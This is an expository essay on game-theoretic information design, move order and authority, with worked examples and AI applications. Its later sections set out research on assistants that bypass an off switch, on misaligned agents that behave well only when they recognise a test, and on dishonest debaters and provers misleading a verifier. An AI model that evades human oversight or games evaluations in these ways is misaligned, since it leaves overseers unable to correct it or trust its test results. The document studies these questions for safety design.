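Σₛ Pr(s) · maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | s] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, ω)]

Seeing a signal can't lower the expected payoff of someone who plays only against nature and revises probabilities correctly. They can choose the best action for each signal, and they can still take the same action whatever the signal, as they would have to without it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) cites a well-known version of this result by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that adding noise to an observation, which he called garbling, can't raise such a person's expected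 payoff.

The inequality assumes that nothing else changes, but other players change their behavior. Suppose a seller and a buyer can trade an item at a fixed price of 5 if both agree. The item is equally likely to be good or faulty.

| | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 10 |
| Faulty | 0 | 2 |

If neither the seller nor the buyer can tell whether the item is good or faulty, it is worth 4 on average to the seller and 6 to the buyer. Both agree to trade at a price of 5, and each gains 1. If only the seller learns the quality, and the buyer still agrees to trade, the seller will keep good items and sell faulty ones, averaging 6.5 instead of 5. But the buyer would then be paying 5 for items worth 2, so the buyer refuses. The seller keeps an item worth 4 on average, and both lose the gain from trade.

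The seller can't fix this by promising to ignore the information. If the buyer believed the promise, the seller would do better by breaking it. It would help if the buyer could verify that the seller doesn't have the information.

*Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) raises the question of whether information can have negative value for all players at once, and the sale is a small example where it does. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who receives it. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of games in which all players benefit from more information. These games have a single efficient combination of payoffs, so the players all want the same result. This describes a team of agents with one shared goal, but not a worker and a checker with different goals.

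### An accurate announcement that hurts everyone

In the sale, the trouble came from one party knowing more than the other, but giving everyone the same information doesn't always prevent trouble. For example, say one of two people will have 100 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to get the 100. Both dislike risk, and each gets a utility of √w from wealth w.

If the two people can sign a contract before anyone knows who is lucky, they agree to share. Each then has 50 for certain, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If a public announcement reveals the lucky one first, that person no longer has a reason to share. Before the announcement, each has an even chance of 100 or 0, and so an expected utility of ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5. A certain 25 would give the same utility, so the announcement costs each of them the equivalent of 25, half their share, even though it is free and accurate and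 leaves total wealth unchanged.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Jacques Drèze had pointed out the possibility earlier. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) works through a related case in which many identical people trade claims to corn. Each has 100 units now and next year will have 200 in one state (probability 0.6) or 80 in the other. Expected utility starts at 9.54. A single person who secretly learns the state can raise their expected utility to 10.21 by selling the claims that will turn out worthless before the price falls, or to 10.88 by also speculating on the price change. If everyone learns the state at once, prices adjust immediately, nobody trades, and expected utility is still 9.54. Individuals would therefore pay to learn the state even though the knowledge is worth nothing to the group.

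Hirshleifer's result changes when people can also redirect production, because public information then leads them to invest in the right thing. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens their ability to insure one another. In the example with 100 and 0, suppose an early public warning lets the unlucky person rescue some of the lost wealth. The warning then does more good than harm only if that person can rescue more than about 17. A designer who also controls the timing can do better by issuing the warning after the two have signed a binding contract to share the risk.

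### The prosecutor and the obedience constraint

A designer can influence behaviour by choosing what information people have. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who picks what a receiver will learn, and a receiver who knows how the sender picked it. The working-paper version (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) takes preferences and initial beliefs as given and treats the sender's choice as a mechanism design problem.

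In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to be right. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can't lie about the results of the investigation but can choose its design, which determines how often guilty and innocent defendants produce each result.

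| Investigation | Conviction rate | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% |

The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees the result "guilty", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and she is willing to convict. The prosecutor can make the test slightly stricter so that she strictly prefers to convict. No investigation can produce more convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. The judge understands all of this and makes no mistake. She is no worse off than with no investigation, as Blackwell's result requires, but she is no better off either.

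The prosecutor's power depends on committing to a test before he sees the evidence. If he could choose what to report afterwards, he would report "guilty" every time and the judge would ignore him. He also needs to know the judge's starting belief, or prior. Suppose he designs the test assuming that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but the judge knows that only 20 per cent are. After a "guilty" result she puts the probability of guilt at about 37 per cent and acquits everyone, so a fully revealing investigation would have served him better. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior that the judge knows. It works out robust investigations and, when there are only two states, the worst-case priors.

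The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended the approach to several players and called it information design. As with the revelation principle, the designer can restrict the search. Instead of considering every possible signal, it can send each player a private recommendation to take some action. Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and let π(a | ω) be the probability that the designer recommends the combination of actions a in that state. If the players have no other information, the designer can induce exactly those rules π that satisfy the obedience constraint:

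Σ μ(ω) π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over all states and all recommendations to the others, and the inequality must hold for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ. This means that a player who hears a recommendation and works out what it reveals about the state and what the others will do must not prefer a different action. In the judge example, suppose the designer recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for a share x of innocent ones. Obedience then requires 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0, so x can be at most 3/7. Because the constraints are linear in π, linear programming can find the best rule when the possibilities are finite.

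The constraint can leave the designer with no room at all. Return to the worker and the checker who choose without seeing each other's choice, and suppose a coordinator sends each of them a private recommendation. Write CI for the probability that it recommends care and inspection, CT for care and trust, SI for sloppiness and inspection, and ST for sloppiness and trust. With the payoffs used earlier, obedience requires:

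- 2·CI ≥ CT, so that the worker takes care when told to
- ST ≥ 2·SI, so that the worker is sloppy when told to be
- SI ≥ CI, so that the checker inspects when told to
- CT ≥ ST, so that the checker trusts when told to

Together these give CT ≥ ST ≥ 2·SI ≥ 2·CI ≥ CT, so all four quantities are equal. Under the only obedient rule, the other player takes care half the time and the checker inspects a third of the time, which is what the two would have done without a coordinator. The coordinator's messages therefore can't raise the checker's payoff.

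Some recent work tries information design on language models, which exchange ordinary sentences instead of signals with agreed probabilities. According to *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the earlier *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) puts the signalling rule into the prompt of the model that receives the message. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* instead has the persuading model explain the rule in the conversation, so no outside party has to set it up. This is more flexible, but stating the rule doesn't bind the model to it. A model that announces how often it will report "guilty" for innocent defendants can still report it every time, and a receiver who suspects this should ignore the message. The obedience constraint also assumes that the receiver draws correct inferences. A model that treated every "guilty" report as true could be persuaded far more often than the judge,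 so the 60 per cent limit isn't guaranteed to hold for language models.

### When should an assistant wait for a person to decide?

The inequality that holds for a lone decision-maker also explains an early result about AI off switches, from the off-switch game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI assistant and a person share one payoff, and the assistant is considering an action worth u to both. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the person decide. Only the person knows u. Waiting yields E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as high as both E[u] from acting and 0 from switching off, so the assistant has a reason not to disable the off switch. If the action is equally likely to bring 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

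This relies on the person knowing everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and let each side see only part of the state. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Another agent supplies code, which is written for either the legacy or the modern version, and only the assistant can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both sides the following payoff, and not running it gives 0:

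| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal plan, and in it the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has no goal of its own and the person is perfectly rational.

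Part of the reason is that waiting carries information. A person who knows the plan can infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is modern. If the assistant could simply tell her the type of code, it could wait every time, and the two would get the highest possible payoff, 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers to the person.

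Partial communication doesn't always make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues give a game in which a larger set of messages for the assistant makes it wait strictly less often in optimal play, and another in which it waits less after the person loses messages. These examples show that such effects can occur, not that they usually do. A designer therefore can't count on a limited channel in either direction to increase deference, even though a complete channel from the assistant to the person allows full deference.

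Extra observations can have the same effect. In a second version of the file example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for her to agree only if the version is 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A at once and wait only with type B, and she should agree if the version is 1.1 or 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks her half as often. This plan avoids the −5 and still runs the code in every other case, which no plan could do when she saw only the first digit, but it requires the assistant to stop asking about type A.

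Because the person and the assistant share a payoff, more information never lowers what they can achieve together with optimal play, as in the class of games where everyone gains from information. This result assumes that the person takes the assistant's plan into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who decides using only what she sees and infers nothing from whether the assistant asked. In one of their examples, giving such a person more detail lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because she then blocks a kind of case in which the assistant could have separated the good actions from the bad.

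Garber and colleagues give designers a reason to consider how often the assistant waits: the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person wants. If it does, the designer's value V should count deference separately, and the design with the highest payoff may not be the best. A designer who cares only about the shared payoff can ignore how often the assistant waits. The results cover a single round in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff and both sides know the structure of the game. They don't show how often the counterexamples resemble real situations.

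### An agent that cannot tell a test from the real task

The off-switch models give the assistant the same goal as the person. A designer who isn't sure of an agent's goal will want to test it first, but a strategic agent may behave well only for the test. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations need to allow for this to predict behaviour in deployment. One response is to merge the agent's information sets so that it can't tell a test from deployment. Similarly, the public inspection rate worked only while the draw stayed hidden from the worker.

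An unusual way to do so is to make a player forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) introduces the idea with a fictional pill that erases chosen memories and can leave a reminder of the erasure. Verifiable forgetting of this kind would have allowed the sale described earlier to go ahead. Developers can already do something comparable with AI systems by running identical copies in parallel or resetting a system to the same initial state before each task. Earlier research on designing information sets assumed that players remember their past moves.

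*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a principal who can use such resets. The agent is misaligned with probability m. If deployed, it takes either a good action, which gives the principal B, or a bad one, which gives the principal −1. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as the principal. A misaligned agent gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Everyone gets 0 if the principal doesn't deploy the agent, and actions in tests don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

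The principal runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy. If the agent could recognise tests, a misaligned one would pass them all and then take the bad action, so the principal would learn nothing from testing. With imperfect recall, all N tests and the real task belong to one information set, so the agent can't tell them apart and must choose a single probability γ of taking the good action each time.

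Suppose the principal deploys only after N good actions in a row. A misaligned agent then expects

γᴺ [R(1 − γ) − γ]

Always choosing the bad action means never being deployed, and always choosing the good one means deployment with a payoff of −1. The agent does best in between, at γ = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1). For R = 1 this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of a good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
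|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each one, because each episode is more likely to be a test. But γ never exceeds R/(R + 1), the point at which deployment stops being worthwhile for the agent, so the chance of a perfect record still falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

The main theorem says what the principal can achieve as the number of tests grows, if it can commit in advance to the tests and the deployment rule. There are two cases:

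- If R ≤ 1/B, the principal's payoff approaches (1 − m)B. This is what it would earn if it could see the agent's type and deployed only aligned agents.
- If R > 1/B, the payoff approaches (1 − m)B + m[B · R/(R + 1) − 1/(R + 1)], which is higher.

In the second case, the misaligned agent wants deployment enough to behave well most of the time, and the principal gains enough from good actions to accept some bad ones. The principal deploys any agent whose share of good actions reaches a cutoff just below R/(R + 1). With R = 3 and B = 2, a misaligned agent takes the good action about three times in four, both in testing and in deployment. The principal earns about 1.25 on average from deploying it and 0 from turning it away.

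Chen and colleagues also consider a principal that cannot commit. It can still screen out misaligned agents, but it loses the extra payoff in the second case. If it were sure to gain by deploying a misaligned agent, it would do so regardless of the test results, and the agent would have no reason to behave well. Imperfect recall matters most when the principal cannot commit. If the agent remembers earlier episodes, a principal that can commit gets the same results by randomizing the number of tests. Without commitment, testing such an agent is useless, because at the last possible episode it knows it is no longer being tested.

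The approach also assumes that the principal can simulate the task and tell good actions from bad ones in every test, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a long business project. It assumes too that the agent understands the structure of the game and chooses consistently across episodes it can't tell apart. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running a system with altered memories could be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

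The tests can differ from the real task. Even if the agent picks up clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment, screening works as the number of tests grows, provided that every clue it could see in deployment keeps appearing in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned agent must sometimes take the bad action after at least one of these clues, so the principal will eventually catch it. If even one clue appears only in deployment, this protection fails, because the agent can behave well until it sees that clue.

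## What changes when the designer decides who moves first?

"Moving first" can mean that one side acts earlier, that the other side sees its choice, or that it can no longer change that choice. A designer can set each of these separately, and acting earlier has no effect by itself.

Suppose a supplier agent either tests its software thoroughly or ships it fast, and a buyer agent places a small or a large order. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff first.

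| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Thorough | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |

The supplier earns more by shipping fast, whatever the buyer orders. If the two choose without seeing each other's choice, the buyer, knowing this, places a small order, and they get 2 and 1. The next table shows what happens when the supplier gets different kinds of "first move".

| What the supplier does first | Equilibrium play | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
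|---|---|---|---|
| Acts earlier, out of the buyer's sight | Fast, small | 2 | 1 |
| Announces a choice that it can still revise | Fast, small | 2 | 1 |
| Makes a binding choice out of the buyer's sight | Fast, small | 2 | 1 |
| Makes a binding choice that the buyer sees | Thorough, large | 4 | 3 |
| Binds itself to a rate of thorough testing that the buyer sees, with a hidden draw | Thorough one time in three, large | 5.33 | 1 |

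The supplier gains from moving first only if its choice is binding and the buyer can see it. If the supplier acts on Monday and the buyer acts on Tuesday without seeing what the supplier did, the buyer's decision points still form one information set, and the game is the same as if they had moved simultaneously. Announcing thorough testing doesn't persuade the buyer if the supplier can go back on it. A binding choice that the buyer can't see doesn't help either, because the supplier would bind itself to shipping fast.

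The supplier gains more from binding itself to a rate of thorough testing than from binding itself to a single action. Testing thoroughly one time in three is just enough to make a large order worth as much to the buyer as a small one, and the supplier keeps the savings from the other two times. The buyer's payoff falls from 3 to 1. A designer who values both sides equally would let the supplier bind itself to an action but not to a rate, because the total payoff is 7 with a binding action and 6.33 with a binding rate.

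### When it pays to lead and when it pays to follow

Commitment helped the supplier, and a general theorem covers such cases. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. For ordinary games, this applies when there are two players with finitely many actions, the leader can commit to any mixture of its actions, and the follower sees the mixture and then chooses a best reply. The theorem compares sets because ties can leave the leader with a range of payoffs, though without such ties the leader has a single equilibrium payoff.

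The proof starts from any equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the simultaneous game. The leader can commit to x\*, and y\* is a best reply to it, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least u₁(x\*, y\*). A different commitment may give the leader more.

The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. The leader's payoff in such an equilibrium is an average over the recommendations that the follower might get, so at least one of them gives the leader that average or more. The leader can commit to the mixture it would play when the follower gets that recommendation, and the recommended action is still a best reply for the follower. A leader that can commit to any mixture can therefore do at least as well without a mediator.

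Much of the power of commitment comes from randomising. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that if a leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game (again leaving aside certain ties). If the leader preferred another action against that reply, it could mix a little of that action into its commitment without changing the reply, and gain, so the original commitment would not have been its best. So if commitment gives a leader more than every simultaneous equilibrium does, the leader's best commitment must be a mixture, like the supplier's rate or the checker's public inspection rate.

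The follower has to see the mixture, though, and a single action reveals little about the probability behind it. People usually have to build up a track record, but an AI may be able to make a commitment credible by sharing some of its code or reasoning, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. AISI also asks which equilibrium concept would then be correct, because subgame perfection may be too narrow for agents that can bind themselves to threats.

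A leader that can commit only partially can do worse than one that can't commit at all. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to staying within some set of actions. If the sets are separate ranges that together cover all the actions, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs from simultaneous play and full commitment. With other collections of sets, it can fall below the leader's lowest payoff from simultaneous play. A designer therefore can't assume that giving an agent a few ways to bind itself will help the agent.

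The theorem compares a player's payoff from leading with the same player's payoff in simultaneous play, not with the payoff from following. A leader who can commit only to a definite action may do worse than in simultaneous play. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hider always loses if the seeker watches them hide.

When two firms compete in a market, whether a firm prefers to move first or second can depend on whether they choose quantities or prices. In the first row below, each firm chooses a quantity, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. In the second, each firm chooses a price, and its sales are 42 minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

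| The firms choose | Each firm's profit if simultaneous | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Prices | 392 | 393.75 | 406.13 |

When firms choose quantities, the leader produces more and the follower has to cut back. When they choose prices, the leader charges more, which lets the follower undercut it and earn more than the leader does. According to *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010), the follower in a broad class of symmetric two-firm games does either better than the leader or worse than it would in simultaneous play. These games have a single symmetric equilibrium, and as the rival's choice increases, the payoff from a firm's best reply either always rises or always falls. In the table, both firms want to lead when they choose quantities and follow when they choose prices, so they are likely to compete for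 the same role if the designer leaves the order to them.

### Why a clock auction is easier than a sealed bid

Move order can matter even when it doesn't change the best plan. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at $10 should bid exactly $10, whatever the others do, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The same person should stay in until the price reaches $10 and then quit. Both forms are strategy-proof, meaning that acting on one's true value is always a best choice, and both give the same result if everyone does so.

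Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains why people find the clock easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every information set where another strategy could first depart from it,

best possible payoff from departing ≤ worst possible payoff from continuing

A form is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy. In an ascending clock auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 gets 0 for certain by quitting when the clock is at $6. Staying in and planning to quit at $10 brings 0 at worst, so staying is obviously right. Above $10, staying can't bring a gain and quitting still brings 0, so the bidder should quit.

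The sealed bid fails this test. A bid of $11 might win the item for $2, a gain of $8, while a bid of $10 might lose and gain nothing. This comparison is misleading because a bid of $10 would also have won at $2, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to notice that. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without comparing cases in this way, knowing only which outcomes each strategy might lead to.

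Li's second theorem is about commitment. If the designer can make each agent only those promises that the agent could catch it breaking, it can carry out exactly the rules that have an obviously strategy-proof form. In a sealed auction, the seller could invent a second bid of $9.99 without the winner knowing. In a clock auction, a bidder who follows the obvious plan never pays more than her value, even if the seller has invented all the other bidders.

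This protection limits what a designer can do. For problems such as selling one item, where each agent is either in or out, Li shows that every obviously strategy-proof form is essentially a generalised clock auction. Some rules have no obviously strategy-proof form, including top trading cycles, a procedure in which people swap the goods they start with, when there are three or more agents. When several items are for sale, an obviously strategy-proof form may have to give up some efficiency. Li cites results that limit this loss to half of the best possible expected welfare when the items are substitutes and the bidders' valuations are independent.

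The revelation principle doesn't help here, because the direct mechanism is often the form that fails. Arribillaga and colleagues point out that the designer has to find a suitable extensive game form for each rule. They argue that searching the class of round table mechanisms is enough, so the designer still has to search, but over fewer forms.

### Error rates in the laboratory

Li tested the idea on 144 students in 36 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either the sealed or the clock auction, then ten rounds of an unfamiliar version with a random mark-up on the price. Li then reshuffled the groups for ten rounds of a game in which players take money prizes in order of priority. Players either ranked the prizes in advance or picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came. For the auctions, the table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest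 value. For the prize game, it gives the share of games that ended differently than they would have if everyone had played their best strategy.

| | Rounds | Sealed bid or ranking | Clock or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with mark-up | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
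| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The errors are large for a game with only one sensible answer. The average error in the sealed auction was more than the profit a winning bidder could expect, which was about $4. In the prize game, the most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first. Li later ran a single round with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large. The error rates were similar, at 40 per cent when participants ranked the prizes and 8 per cent when they picked in turn.

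People also make such mistakes when far more is at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, where an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining by misreporting preferences. In a survey, 17 per cent of applicants said they had submitted an untruthful ranking. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23 per cent of medical students who had just been through the system submitted untruthful rankings.

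Later work suggests that the order of moves explains only part of the clock's advantage. Li's standard clock also showed how many bidders were still in. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs human bidding errors from published experiments and expresses them as a percentage of the average correct bid. Errors are 9.3 per cent with sealed bids, 5.8 per cent with a clock that hides when others leave, and 3.5 per cent with one that shows it. About two-fifths of the improvement therefore comes with the extra information, though the figures rest on published averages rather than individual bids. The paper also cites an experiment in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock play out the result. After a few rounds, they bid more truthfully than people in an ordinary sealed auction. Obvious strategy-proofness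 can't explain this, because the bidders still choose a sealed bid. Li acknowledged that the definition leaves out such framing effects.

### Do language models find the clock easier too?

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid in sealed-bid and clock auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. Bidders in the clock auction could not see when others dropped out. In the sealed-bid auction, all four models bid too low on average, whereas people usually bid too high.

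| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, but the very large errors of $10 to $20 mostly disappeared as well.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to help the models without changing the game form. In a second task, where students rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places, a short explanation of why honest ranking is safe cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved the errors in both tasks. Prompts to plan ahead or to think about what opponents believed made play worse overall. When the models' bids improved in the auctions, their stated plans didn't show a matching gain in understanding, so a designer should judge a game form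 by what agents do under it rather than by how they explain themselves.

These are old models, which Zhu and colleagues chose because they still made errors. More capable ones already play almost truthfully and have little to gain. Shah and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bids almost exactly as theory predicts in the auctions where they could observe it. The argument from limited reasoning will therefore probably matter less as agents improve, but Li's second theorem doesn't depend on limited reasoning. A very capable agent that can't check whether the designer is applying the stated rules still has reason to prefer a clock.

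### Should a verifier commit before the prover?

Some methods of training AI systems set a weak but trusted verifier against a strong prover trained to convince it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) compares simultaneous and sequential versions of this game to find those with equilibria in which the verifier can rely on what it accepts.

A small example shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose 30 per cent of submitted programs are correct. The prover wants the verifier to accept every program, while the verifier wants to accept only the correct ones. The prover can attach a valid proof only to a correct program, but it can make a claim without proof about any program.

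| Who commits first | What can happen in equilibrium | How often the verifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs, and the prover supplies them | 100% |
| Neither | The same, or the verifier rejects everything and the prover offers no proofs | 100% or 70% |
| Prover | It makes bare claims for all the correct programs and three in seven of the faulty ones, and the verifier accepts them | 70% |

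A verifier that moves first should be strict, because the prover will exploit any looser rule. If both move at once, the strict rule is still an equilibrium, but so is a breakdown in which neither side has a reason to change. Letting the verifier move first removes the breakdown, much as Moore and Repullo used stages to remove unwanted equilibria. A prover that moves first is in the position of the prosecutor who designs the investigation. The prover withholds proofs it could have supplied, and the verifier does no better than if it rejected everything.

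For a neural network, commitment can simply mean that its parameters stop changing. Anil and colleagues tested such a commitment on two algorithmic tasks by freezing a trained verifier and then optimising the prover's messages to convince it, and the verifier's rule remained reliable.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extends the framework to longer exchanges and several provers, with experiments on comparing graphs and checking code with language models. Longer exchanges let the verifier ask questions that depend on earlier answers. The verifier can then commit to how it will question the prover as well as to a rule for accepting, which gives the prover less opportunity to prepare a misleading answer.

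In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In the original proposal, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' *AI safety via debate* (2018), the debaters take turns. Instead, both could write each round's argument without seeing the other's. To see what this changes, suppose a dishonest debater can make either of two false claims, and an honest one has room to rebut only one. The judge gets the answer right only if the honest debater rebuts the claim that the dishonest one made.

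The judge is always right when the dishonest debater speaks first and always wrong when the honest one does, because the dishonest debater then makes the other claim. When they argue simultaneously, the honest debater has to guess, and the judge is right half the time. The designer doesn't know who is honest, so if the debaters take turns, the best it can do is choose the order at random, which also makes the judge right half the time.

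Giving each debater a second turn doesn't help if the dishonest one can save its claim for the end. But if the judge ignores any claim a debater first makes in its last turn, the honest debater can always reply, and the judge is right under every order. In this example, the rule about late claims matters more than the choice between simultaneous and alternating turns. In real debates, though, a judge may not recognise a new claim or a good rebuttal. AISI's agenda lists as an open question under what assumptions debate fails when the debaters strategically choose what to reveal.

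### Order in the rules and order in the prompt

With language models, "order" can also mean the order in which a prompt lists the options. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this order affects models in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. It shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs, because it doesn't change who sees or decides anything.

Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to turn a public catalogue of AI risks into stories about two parties, such as rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story follows one of six standard games, and both parties choose at the same time. Fifteen models recommended an action to each side. Their choices produced the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases, with a low of 33 per cent for Qwen3 30B and a high of 87 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The average was 47 per cent in the Prisoner's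 Dilemma, where each side gains by not cooperating, and 80 per cent in games where the two sides only have to pick the same option.

In those matching games, the models succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the payoffs and listed the options in the usual order. Shuffling the list lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. Some had evidently been coordinating by picking the first option. The success rates of the more advanced models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fell by only 3 to 6 points.

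Wording also affected the results. Adding explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken made the models 10.6 points less likely to reach the best joint result, although the stories already described the same incentives. In Chicken, each side wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result is a crash if neither swerves.

Cobben and colleagues then tested five changes to the rules on six models. Without the changes, the models reached the best joint result 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommends actions raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, and non-binding messages increased them to 26 per cent. After reading that the other side would swerve, the models often went straight.

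A contract that bound both sides to swerve would have made crashes impossible, but in these tests the contract was only a paragraph added to the prompt, and each model was still free to choose. Going straight is the best reply to an opponent who is sure to swerve, so each side behaved like a follower facing a leader committed to swerving, although neither had committed. The results show how models respond to a description of a contract, not how well an enforced one would work. The same caution applies to the mediator's 31 points.

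In the simulated online marketplace that Shah and colleagues built, changing how an auction ended had a large effect on when language models bid. When the auction ended at a fixed time, the models placed 63 per cent of the decisive bids in the last period. When a late bid extended the auction, the figure fell to 7 per cent. Incentives can explain the drop, because an extension gives rivals time to respond to a late bid. But last-minute bidding on eBay is well known, and the models may partly have been repeating advice from their training data.

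An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing the rules and the wording independently. One test tells a model that it moves first and varies only whether the other player will see its move. If the model responds to incentives, its choice should depend on this. Another test keeps the rules fixed and shuffles the options or drops the word "first". If that changes the model's choice, the cause is how it reads the prompt.

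## What changes when the designer decides who has authority?

Giving an agent authority is most useful when it knows something that the principal, the party it works for, doesn't. The principal then benefits from the agent's information but suffers from its bias, the gap between what the agent and the principal want. A principal who keeps all the authority avoids the bias but wastes the information, so designers usually look for an arrangement between full delegation and none.

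### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. If an AI agent needs a person's approval for every action, that person has formal authority over all of its actions. But if the person has no time to study the agent's proposals, the agent has most of the real authority.

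Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who has the information, which depends on who has formal authority. Giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative, but the principal loses control.

Suppose a principal and an agent have to choose a project. The principal gets 1 from its own favourite and α from the agent's. The agent gets 1 from its own favourite and nothing from the principal's. Most other projects are so bad that nobody would choose one blindly. The agent can find the projects with probability e by investigating, which lowers its payoff by e²/2.

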